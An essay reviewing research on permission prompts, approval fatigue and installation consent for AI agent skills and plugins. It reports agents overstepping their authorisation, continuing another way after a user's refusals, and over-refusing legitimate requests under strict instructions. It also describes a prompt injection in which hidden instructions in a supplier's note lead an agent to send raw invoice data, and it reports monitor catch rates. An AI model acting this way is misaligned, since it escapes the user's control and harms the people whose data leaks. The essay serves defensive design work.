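People who see too many prompts may start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission prompts. Like click-through rates for browser warnings, that figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may have been reasonable.

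Before testing a new permission system called Conleash, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 users of AI agents how they handled permission prompts. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. In the larger survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent of software practitioners said they read requests carefully, but a third said they had become less careful over time. People rarely overstate their own carelessness, so the true share of careless users may be higher.

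Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including a few of the same cases, the prompt had lacked the information the user needed to judge the request. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine and doesn't show any code hidden in the script, but approving it lets that code run. The email skill's script could hide code in the same way.

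Public reports can't show how often fatigue leads to damage, because few people would report a prompt that worked. Some users may also have turned prompts off for convenience rather than because of fatigue. But among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 40 percent involved losses that users could not recover.

### What developers weigh

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98 percent) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. More than 80 percent were more willing to grant a permission if its scope was clearly limited or if the agent was working in an isolated environment. About two thirds were less willing if a request didn't fit the task.

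Of these developers, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59 percent said the same about email or other personal information. By their own account, most of them would therefore refuse the email skill whatever its score. However, they may have been thinking mainly of coding agents, which seldom need access to email.

Work pressure could override these preferences. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described telling the agent to generate it, reading nothing, and shipping the result if it worked. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what someone wants.

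Developers also cared whether the agent did only what they had asked, which a permission doesn't guarantee. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the earlier refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object only to opening that file, or to anything that requires the password, and a "Deny" button doesn't distinguish between the two.

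### Whether a task needs the data

People can only judge whether a request fits a task if they know what the task requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, five of which included data that the task didn't need. For each item, people could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once, or never share. Every question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

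People's decisions varied widely with the subject of the request. They chose "always share" for 56 percent of requests about entertainment and 22 percent of those about finance. Participants who considered travel a privacy concern chose that option for 20 percent of travel requests, compared with 36 percent among all participants. Decisions also varied with the kind of data. People withheld social security numbers 46 percent of the time when the task required them, but shared the name of a workspace 89 percent of the time when the task didn't need it.

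Sharing too much was more common than sharing too little, and the main reason seems to be that people misjudged what the task needed. They shared unneeded data 78 percent of the time when they thought it was necessary, and 37.5 percent of the time when they recognised that it was not. Correctly telling people which data a task needs could therefore prevent many of these mistakes, but not all. The researchers decided what counted as necessary. Nobody's real data was at stake, so people may have shared more than they usually would.

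Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict each person's answers from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85 percent of the time, so it could spare users many prompts. But what people choose is not always good for them, and a model trained on the decisions of people who share too much will do the same.

### Showing the consequence of an action

A request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks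 the user's instruction.

The researchers tested four ways of presenting permission requests, each with 20 volunteers. Every participant decided on six legitimate and six unsafe requests, making 960 decisions in total. The first version, the conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth used the facts in the log to state the action's consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

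| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Assembled consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two versions contained the same facts. If the fourth had added facts, people might have decided better because they knew more, not because the information was easier to use. The researchers also left out verdicts such as "violation", because people could have followed one without understanding it, just as participants in the app experiments could follow a score. Any difference in people's decisions between these two versions should therefore come from how the versions organised the facts.

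After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the assembled consequence than with the log, but this difference is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. To detect a difference of this size reliably, a study would need roughly 460 unsafe requests per interface, even if every decision were independent, and this one had 120. Most of the improvement over the conventional prompt came from giving people more information. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the assembled consequence and the log.

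People approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with each added layer of information. This would matter more outside the laboratory, where probably far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. Suppose 1 request in 100 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the conventional prompt with the assembled consequence would stop about three more unsafe actions and about 58 more legitimate ones. If the median times were typical, it would also take people almost five hours longer. The change could be worthwhile before an agent sends a client's file to a stranger, but hardly before every folder search.

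The statement of the consequence is also only as accurate as the software that produces it. In a separate test, the monitor behind the fourth version caught 89 percent of 120 violations. When the monitor blocked actions by itself, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52. The participants saw only correct statements, so the study has the same gap as the experiments with app scores. Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to test whether people notice wrong or incomplete summaries.

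### Rules written in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead set rules once and let the agent follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, actions that went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

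One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model approved eight actions and left the other ten, including every action that overreached, for the participant to decide. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

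| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules therefore had about 20 percentage points less protection than those who decided on each action. The gap between the rule-writing group and the group with automatic review was smaller and not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Recruitment for the rule-writing group continued after the other groups were full, so its later members were not randomly assigned. The original randomised sample gave a similar result, but included only 16 people in that group.

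The rules blocked so little of the overreach mainly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of those prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had explicitly approved 133. If the group had approved prompts as rarely as the people who decided every time, its rules would have blocked about 61 percent of the overreach, slightly more than deciding every time did.

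It isn't clear why people approved more requests after writing rules. Their rules may have already filtered out the actions they most disliked, leaving more acceptable requests. But that can't explain the whole difference. Even if people would have refused every overreach action that their rules settled automatically, the expected approval rate for the rest would be about 50 percent, not 67. Perhaps writing rules also made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

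Some overreach is welcome. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, although they hadn't asked for one. Excluding that call, people who wrote rules still approved 61 percent of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 32 percent among those who decided every time.

People may avoid firm rules because the categories are too broad. Someone who allows spending can't tell what the agent will buy, and someone who forbids it can't have the agent pay for a ride to the airport. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, though people couldn't have known that when they set the rule. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask".

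The test of Conleash suggests that people are more willing to give an agent lasting permission when that permission is narrow. An ordinary prompt might let someone "always allow" a search tool, and that permission then covers every folder on the computer. Conleash offers narrower choices, such as always allowing searches within one project folder, and prompts the user again if the agent goes outside it. The 16 participants chose some form of "always allow" in 46.3 percent of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompt. These narrower permissions let 42 percent of the agent's tool calls go ahead without another prompt.

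Li, Khabra and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions with coding agents. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised 291 times, such as by deleting a folder in a different project. Conleash caught 278 of these cases, while permanent approval of a whole tool caught none. Many of these actions may have been harmless, and people can still approve the requests Conleash shows them. The user study measured which permissions people granted and how they felt about the prompts, so it doesn't show that Conleash improved their decisions, but it does fit with Yan's results. People may be willing to make a permanent decision when they can see a specific action and the limit of what they're allowing.

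### When the agent misleads the user or makes the decision

People who review an agent's request often rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that attackers had compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed anything wrong. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because they made it seem transparent. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt people and give them something they can check quickly. A malicious skill could compromise an agent in the same way, so permission prompts should take their facts from a record of the agent's actions, not from its description of them.

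Sometimes the agent answers the permission request itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents running on four models responded to phone-style permission requests during tasks such as setting an alarm. Depending on the model, the agents granted between 26 and 69 percent of the requests that the task didn't need. The name on the request also affected their decisions. During a calendar task, the agents granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar app, but none of 32 otherwise identical requests that appeared to come from a music app.

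Stricter instructions nearly eliminated the unnecessary grants, but they also cut approval of legitimate requests to between 16 and 53 percent. Agents, like people, can look safer by refusing more. They can also rely too heavily on an endorsement. Xie and colleagues found that agents that almost never installed harmful skills became much more likely to install them after an earlier step had presented the skills as reviewed.

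### From single actions to installation

Someone reviewing a run-time request knows what task the agent is working on, and both the developers and Wu's participants relied on this when deciding. But someone installing an extension has to imagine the tasks. Of these experiments, Yan's rule-writing is the closest to installing an extension, because people had to decide about actions they hadn't yet seen. Most postponed the decision. A person installing a skill can do the same only if the agent will ask again later, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* warns that it may not.

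The results of Hossain and colleagues make it plausible that an installation page would also work better if it stated consequences. But the page can only describe what might happen, whereas at run time the software can describe a particular file going to a particular person. No experiment has tested whether people use a statement about possible consequences equally well.

People are unlikely to refuse installations at the same rates as they refused run-time requests. Refusing one action usually lets the rest of the task continue, whereas refusing to install the email skill means getting no summaries. Participants in these studies also saw many bad requests within a few minutes, which probably kept them alert. A person choosing from a registry may install dozens of extensions before encountering a malicious one.

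Good run-time prompts also can't replace a careful decision about installation, because an extension can do harm without triggering a prompt. For example, if money-radar's publisher edited its product list, the agent wouldn't need permission to recommend a different product. A person could read every prompt carefully and still get the advice that paid the publisher most.

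## Which installation designs could give meaningful consent

Meaningful consent to an extension requires disclosure, understanding, a real choice, a specific scope and a way to withdraw. The table compares seven installation designs against these conditions. Most of the table's judgements are inferences from other settings, as the last column shows.

| Design | Conditions it helps with | What it leaves out | Where the evidence comes from |
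|---|---|---|---|
| A number alone | A little disclosure | Whatever the number sums up | App store experiments |
| A number with its reasons | Disclosure | Understanding, for people who can't check the reasons | Real scanner reports, one small class |
| Separate answers to separate questions | Disclosure, some understanding | Choice and scope | Inferred from app stores |
| Consequences with an example | Understanding | Choice and scope | Inferred from run-time requests |
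| A narrow grant with later requests | Choice, scope, withdrawal | Understanding | Phones, small tests with agents |
| Blocking clear malware | None directly, but it leaves fewer questions | Malware nobody has recognised | Inferred from browsers and their stores |
| Asking again when an update widens access | Scope, withdrawal | Changes outside the package | Inferred, plus one company's test |

### When, where and how to ask

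*A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices*, by Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, offers a useful way to sort installation designs. It classifies notices by timing, channel, modality (whether people see, hear or feel the notice) and control. Schaub (2019) lists six times for showing a notice: at setup, just in time, when the context calls for it, periodically, persistently and on demand. The channel can be the device in use, a secondary one such as a website, or a public sign. Control can be blocking, which makes people respond before they continue; non-blocking, which lets them carry on; or decoupled, which puts the choice somewhere else.

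A score on a registry's page is a notice that appears around setup but does not block installation. The page is also separate from the terminal, so someone who pastes an installation command there may never open it. If the agent displayed the notice itself, it would reach these users too. If the notice were machine-readable, an employer's software could check it and refuse the extension even if no one read it.

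Schaub favours showing notices after installation for some kinds of access. *Better Design Improves Understanding of Online Privacy Notices* (Spice, 2016) reports an example in which a notice shown when an app tries to open the contact list works better than a mention of contacts at installation. *Designing Meaningful Privacy* (Feng and Yao, 2021) includes personalised timing in a similar scheme for privacy choices. With personalised timing, an agent could ask the lawyer before each use of the mailbox but ask the student only once.

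### A number, and the reasons behind it

A number alone can change what people choose, as it did in the app experiments, but it discloses very little. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a trust score that combines four signals, each between 0 and 1:

T = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

Provenance covers who published the skill, behaviour covers what it does, community covers how widely people use it, and history covers its record of vulnerabilities. A skill scores 0.82 overall if its results are perfect except for a 0.4 in behaviour, a 0.4 in provenance, or a 0.1 in community. A person who sees only "82" can't tell whether the skill may be mishandling data, has a publisher who hasn't fully proved their identity, or may simply be new.

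Giving reasons for a score can fix this for people who are able to check them. agentskill.sh gave a skill called skill-trust-auditor 63 out of 100 and listed five issues, one of them critical, with the line of text behind each. The critical one, "`exec()` with user-controlled input", looks like an item on the skill's own list of dangers to search for. A programmer could notice this and discount the finding. Most other people would see the words "critical" and "command execution" and have no way to judge them.

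Even people with security training can check the wrong part of a skill. The three skills in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* all had harmless scripts, and the danger was in their instructions and settings. Students who found nothing wrong in a script tended to conclude that the skill was safe. The students had to write down a recommendation before seeing the scanner's finding, so that the scanner would not replace their judgement.

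Ten of the 11 students who answered the survey said the scanner had added something. One had not realised that a setting called "persistence" would keep the agent running in the background. But some students only copied the finding down. The activity also took two class sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, and hardly anyone would spend that long deciding whether to install an email summary tool.

### What ClawHub shows now

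ClawHub has moved away from a single number. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, each release has an audit status, which is advice on what to do with the result, and a separate risk level, which describes how much power the release has.

| Audit status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first; the release may still be legitimate |
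| Warn | Use extra caution, because of a high-impact concern or warning sign |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audits have not finished |
| Error | ClawHub could not complete the audit |

The risk level is Low, Medium or High. A skill that publishes posts might show "Review" with "Medium" risk, which means that it appears to fit its purpose but can act through the user's account, not that it is malicious.

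The findings come underneath, usually with an explanation of what each one means and why ClawHub flagged it, a quote of the relevant text and a recommendation. For example, ClawHub warned that one skill's installer runs a script from a web address whose contents can change, so the code may differ from what the audit covered. It recommended using a fixed release instead. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings.

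The writing is not always so clear. The audit page for ClawHub's *Agent Marketplace*, a tool for finding and installing skills, first describes the tool's installation path as "under-scoped for safely downloading code-like packages". It then lists two medium-severity findings, with confidence levels of 85 and 89 percent, and notes that the VirusTotal data is out of date. The note is useful because it shows a gap that an average would hide, but few people outside software will understand the opening sentence.

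Every published skill also has a Skill Card, which follows an open format from NVIDIA. The card names the publisher and source, describes what the skill can do, and gives the result from ClawScan, ClawHub's automated reviewer. OpenClaw writes that ClawHub verifies this information rather than taking it from the publisher's description. People can read the card in a tab on the skill's page or in a terminal, so they don't have to visit the page to see it.

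This display handles a case like granola far better than a score of 100 does, since a legitimate skill can have a lot of power. The experiment with separate risk categories for apps also suggests that people can use more than one rating. But ClawHub's two labels overlap. "High" risk can mean great power, severe findings or signs of malice, so it doesn't distinguish a legitimate but powerful skill from a malicious one. A powerful skill may also be unable to get a "Pass", which requires that nothing above low risk turned up.

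Cautions may also be too common. In ClawHub's published data, 25,504 of 67,453 skills (38 percent) had a "suspicious" verdict. If those skills now show "Review" or "Warn", many people will probably stop reading the cautions.

OpenClaw's published evidence is about the scanners, and no published study appears to have tested the display or the cards on users. It is unknown whether people can tell the two labels apart, whether they open the findings, or whether they install fewer harmful skills as a result.

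Neither label covers whether the skill is useful. *SkillAudit* (2026) splits the decision to install a skill into separate questions about usefulness, cost and safety, and calls for evidence such as network logs to support each finding. With either label, the person can still only accept or reject the whole skill.

### Stating what could happen

Prompts that stated consequences worked better than conventional prompts at run time, and an installation page could give examples of consequences too. For the social media plugin RADAAR, the page might read: "This plugin can publish posts from your company's account. You can delete a post, but some people will already have seen it." The second sentence follows Salerno and colleagues' suggestion that permission systems make clear which actions people can undo.

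Few publishers provide the material for such a page. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) checked 878 cybersecurity SKILL.md files for four kinds of text that help a reader know what to expect.

| Support for understanding | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| What the skill needs, such as inputs or tools | 92.1% |
| What it produces | 63.0% |
| Where its abilities end | 51.4% |
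| An example, such as a sample result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

If publishers had added the four kinds of help independently, about 5.7 percent of the files would have had all four. The actual share is less than half that, so publishers who gave one kind were, if anything, less likely to give the others.

Wen measured wording with automatic rules and did not check the results by hand or test any readers. A heading called "Usage" could count as an example even if it explained nothing. Skills for other purposes might do better or worse. Wen then looked closely at six skills that detect suspicious network traffic, and only one gave a concrete sample. For the other five, a reader would typically have had to open the code to learn what to type or what results to expect.

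An example can also mislead. A publisher will pick a case that works, and a harmless sample can distract from what else the skill can do. A registry could reduce this problem by running the example itself and adding a consequence that the publisher would rather leave out. This would take more work than a scan, and someone would have to keep the text accurate through every update. The registry should also say when it doesn't know something. The system that Hossain and colleagues tested has a separate "unknown" result, so that missing evidence never counts as safe.

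### A small grant that can grow

Narrowing a grant changes what a person agrees to, which better wording can't do. Android moved in this direction when it let people refuse one permission and keep the app. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes something similar for MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest that briefly describes the server's purpose and lists the kinds of resources it may use. The user then approves particular resources, such as one folder or one web address. If the agent asks for a permission outside the manifest, the system stops it.

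Conleash, the permission system that offers narrow forms of "always allow", also accepts firm rules in ordinary language. In Li and colleagues' test, 16 people wrote 48 such rules, and Conleash enforced 45 correctly. It failed on vague rules such as "don't touch my photos". It also can't handle time limits such as "allow for today", which would suit someone trying out an extension.

In the class on agent skills, students could approve a skill, reject it, or require changes. If they required changes, they had to name the instruction or setting they objected to. For instance, a skill that saved reminders in its own SKILL.md would still be useful if it saved them in another file. A registry could offer such changes as choices on the installation page, which would make it much easier for users to refuse.

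The main drawback of a narrow grant is that it leads to more requests later. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote rules mostly chose "ask" and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. A narrow grant therefore works best if it covers the extension's ordinary job completely, so that new requests are rare and informative.

The limit also has to work in practice. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation, "never" rules that relied on this sorting failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked. A read-only login is more dependable for the email skill, because the mail service will block outgoing messages regardless of the skill's instructions.

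Withdrawing consent needs similar care. Li and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol defines no way to revoke a permission, so revocation depends on the agent software. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* adds that a skill able to write files can change the standing instructions an agent reads in every session, including sessions that never use the skill. Deleting the skill would not undo those changes, so a narrow grant should exclude the files that hold these instructions.

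### Taking malware out of the choice

ClawHub advises users not to install skills it marks "Malicious", but a registry that is confident in this verdict can refuse the installation, as browsers do when they disable harmful extensions. In ClawHub's data, 206 skills, or 0.3 percent of the total, had a malicious verdict. People could check that many by hand before blocking them, and honest publishers would need a way to appeal. Blocking every suspicious skill as well would remove 38 percent of the catalogue.

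Blocking supports consent but doesn't create it. It leaves users with fewer questions, all of them real trade-offs between usefulness and risk. This should make people more willing to read the questions, although that is an inference from research on habituation.

Some malware will get past the scan. Fadilpašić (2026) reported several other harmful skills in June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, including two that stole information from Macs. The page should therefore state what the scan covered.

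### When an update widens access

A person who installs a skill agrees to one version of it. Software can detect later changes by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in the files does. Workloft, a small company that runs its own agents, did this for 60 skills, plugins and local MCP packages. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, report that a daily check takes about six seconds and lists every changed file. The check handled all ten test cases correctly, including a single line added to a skill's instructions, a change the company's earlier scan had missed.

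A hash also changes when a publisher corrects a spelling mistake. If people had to approve every change, they would soon approve changes without reading them. A better trigger for approval is an increase in access: "Version 2.2 can also send email. Allow this, or keep version 2.1?" Without the option to keep the old version, people would have to accept the new access or lose an extension they rely on.

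Staying on an old version may leave security flaws in place. Workloft waits 14 days before it trusts a changed skill, unless someone gives a written reason to go ahead sooner. The delay gives others time to discover an attack, but it can also hold up an urgent fix.

Some changes would never trigger the question. A publisher could turn malicious without asking for new access, as ShadyPanda did with its browser extensions. An extension could also fetch new instructions from a web address, a risk that Snyk flags. The initial page should disclose this kind of connection, since users won't be asked about it later.

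### The email skill on two screens

Suppose the score-only screen for the email skill reads: "Morning Mail Summary. Safety score 82/100, Good. Install or cancel?" The score gives a vague hint about whether the skill is malicious. It doesn't show how much damage the skill could do even if it isn't malicious, and it doesn't help the student or the lawyer decide whether the summaries are worth the risk.

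The second screen is an invented combination of the designs above.

| Text on the redesigned screen | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| "We found no known malware in version 2.1. One of our three scanners has not finished." | Is it malicious? |
| "We have checked the publisher's email address but not their identity." | Is it malicious? |
| "This skill can read every message in the folders you choose. It can't send, change or delete messages." | How much damage could it do? |
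| "It sends the text to the company that runs your agent's language model. Removing the skill won't take that text back." | How much damage could it do? |
| "Example: at 7 a.m. it reads 40 new messages and writes: Three people need a reply." | Is it worth it to me? |
| "Do these folders contain anything that other people trust you to keep private?" | Is it worth it to me? |
| "Choose one folder for 30 days, choose the whole inbox, compare skills that need less access, or cancel." | Is it worth it to me? |
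| "If an update needs more access, we will ask you first." | How much damage could it do? |

The score could stay behind a link, next to the findings. The screen gives users only part of the answer to the first question, because no scan can prove that a publisher is honest. They have to answer the last question themselves, but the screen gives them the facts they need.

Letting the lawyer choose which folders to connect could help the most. Connecting the whole mailbox made sense only if the risk of a leak was below 0.05 percent. If the lawyer connects only a folder of newsletters, the summaries are worth just $10 a year, but a leak would cost only $200, so any risk below 5 percent is acceptable. The risk after a clean scan was 0.25 percent in the earlier example, so the lawyer should install the skill with this smaller grant, even without a better scanner.

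All this depends on the statements being true. If the skill could send mail after all, the screen would be more harmful than a vague score, because people would have relied on a specific promise. A fair test of the two screens would therefore include some false statements.

### Where a score belongs

Scores are still useful, mostly for ranking many extensions. A person comparing a dozen email skills could sort them by how much access they need and start with the least powerful one that does the job. The registry should sort by one measure at a time and treat small differences as ties.

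Registries can also use scores to decide which skills their reviewers read first. *Cross-Layer Misalignment Detection in Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a model that checks whether a skill's description matches its instructions and files. A registry could send the skills with the worst results to manual review before publishing them. In the earlier example, only 15 percent of the language-model scanner's flags were right, which is a poor basis for warning users. But reviewers who read 100 flagged skills would find about 15 that needed attention, compared with 5 in a random hundred. A false alarm would take them a few minutes to check and wouldn't mislead users.

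Administrators can set thresholds for a whole organisation, though Workloft's experience suggests using these thresholds to start a review. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran SkillSpector without its language model. Almost all of the 15 skills that received a do-not-install rating were official plugins from the companies that make the agents.

In November the company tried a stricter rule that stopped any skill with a high or critical finding. The rule blocked 9 of 10 malicious skills the company had written as a test, according to Alfred and Bob (2026) in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*. The scan of 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files also produced 276 high or critical findings. The company checked each one by hand, and 269 were false alarms. The other seven were accurate, but none identified anything malicious.

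Suppose a threshold catches 90 percent of malicious skills but also stops 28 percent of sound ones, roughly the share that SkillSpector rejected in September. If 10 of 1,000 skills are malicious, an administrator would have to review about 290 skills to find 9 of them. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 48 hours. A large company might accept this, especially since it can record its decisions and review only new skills, but a family or small office could not.

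### If people read only the number

The redesigned screen takes perhaps half a minute to read, and many people won't spend that long. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) concludes from a literature review that users routinely ignore such messages. Reading also takes effort. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the average mental workload rating was 27 out of 100 with the conventional prompt and 43 with the statement of consequences.

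A useful message can be nearly as short as a score. If people will read only one line, it should state the main consequence of installing the extension, such as "Can read your email, can't send any," which takes about two seconds to read. The "Privacy Facts" checklist also changed which apps people chose without any number, at least when the apps were otherwise similar.

Several of these designs limit the harm to people who read nothing. If the registry makes the narrowest grant the default, someone who clicks through the screen would still get a skill with no known malware and access to only a single folder, and would be asked before any update that needs more. They still haven't given meaningful consent, because they don't know what they agreed to.

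### Letting experts or employers decide

Many people would gladly leave the decision to someone else. Before the class on agent skills, 7 of the 11 students surveyed said they would judge new software partly by its source, other people's reviews or whether it complied with a policy. An expert can also do things an ordinary user can't, such as testing an extension on a separate computer.

Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, describes how a company could keep approved skills in a shared repository, give each one an owner, and require a short security checklist for every change. Employees would install a fixed version from the repository. This suits a workplace because the company can afford the reviews and often bears the loss if a skill causes harm. A law firm, for example, is entitled to forbid a skill that could expose its clients' confidential information.

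Experts are still better placed to answer the first two installation questions than the third. They can look for malware and measure access, although they often disagree. They don't know how much the summaries are worth to a particular person. An employer's interests may also differ from those of the people affected. A firm might welcome a skill that reads its employees' mail, while the employees and the people who write to them lose some privacy.

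People at home usually have no administrator. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that official guidance still amounts to telling users to install skills only from trusted sources, which leaves them to work out whom to trust. The registry and the agent's maker therefore have to block malware and enforce limits for them. At work, an employer can set limits and let employees choose within them. A law firm could forbid any skill that reads client mail, for example, and let each lawyer decide whether newsletter summaries are worth having.
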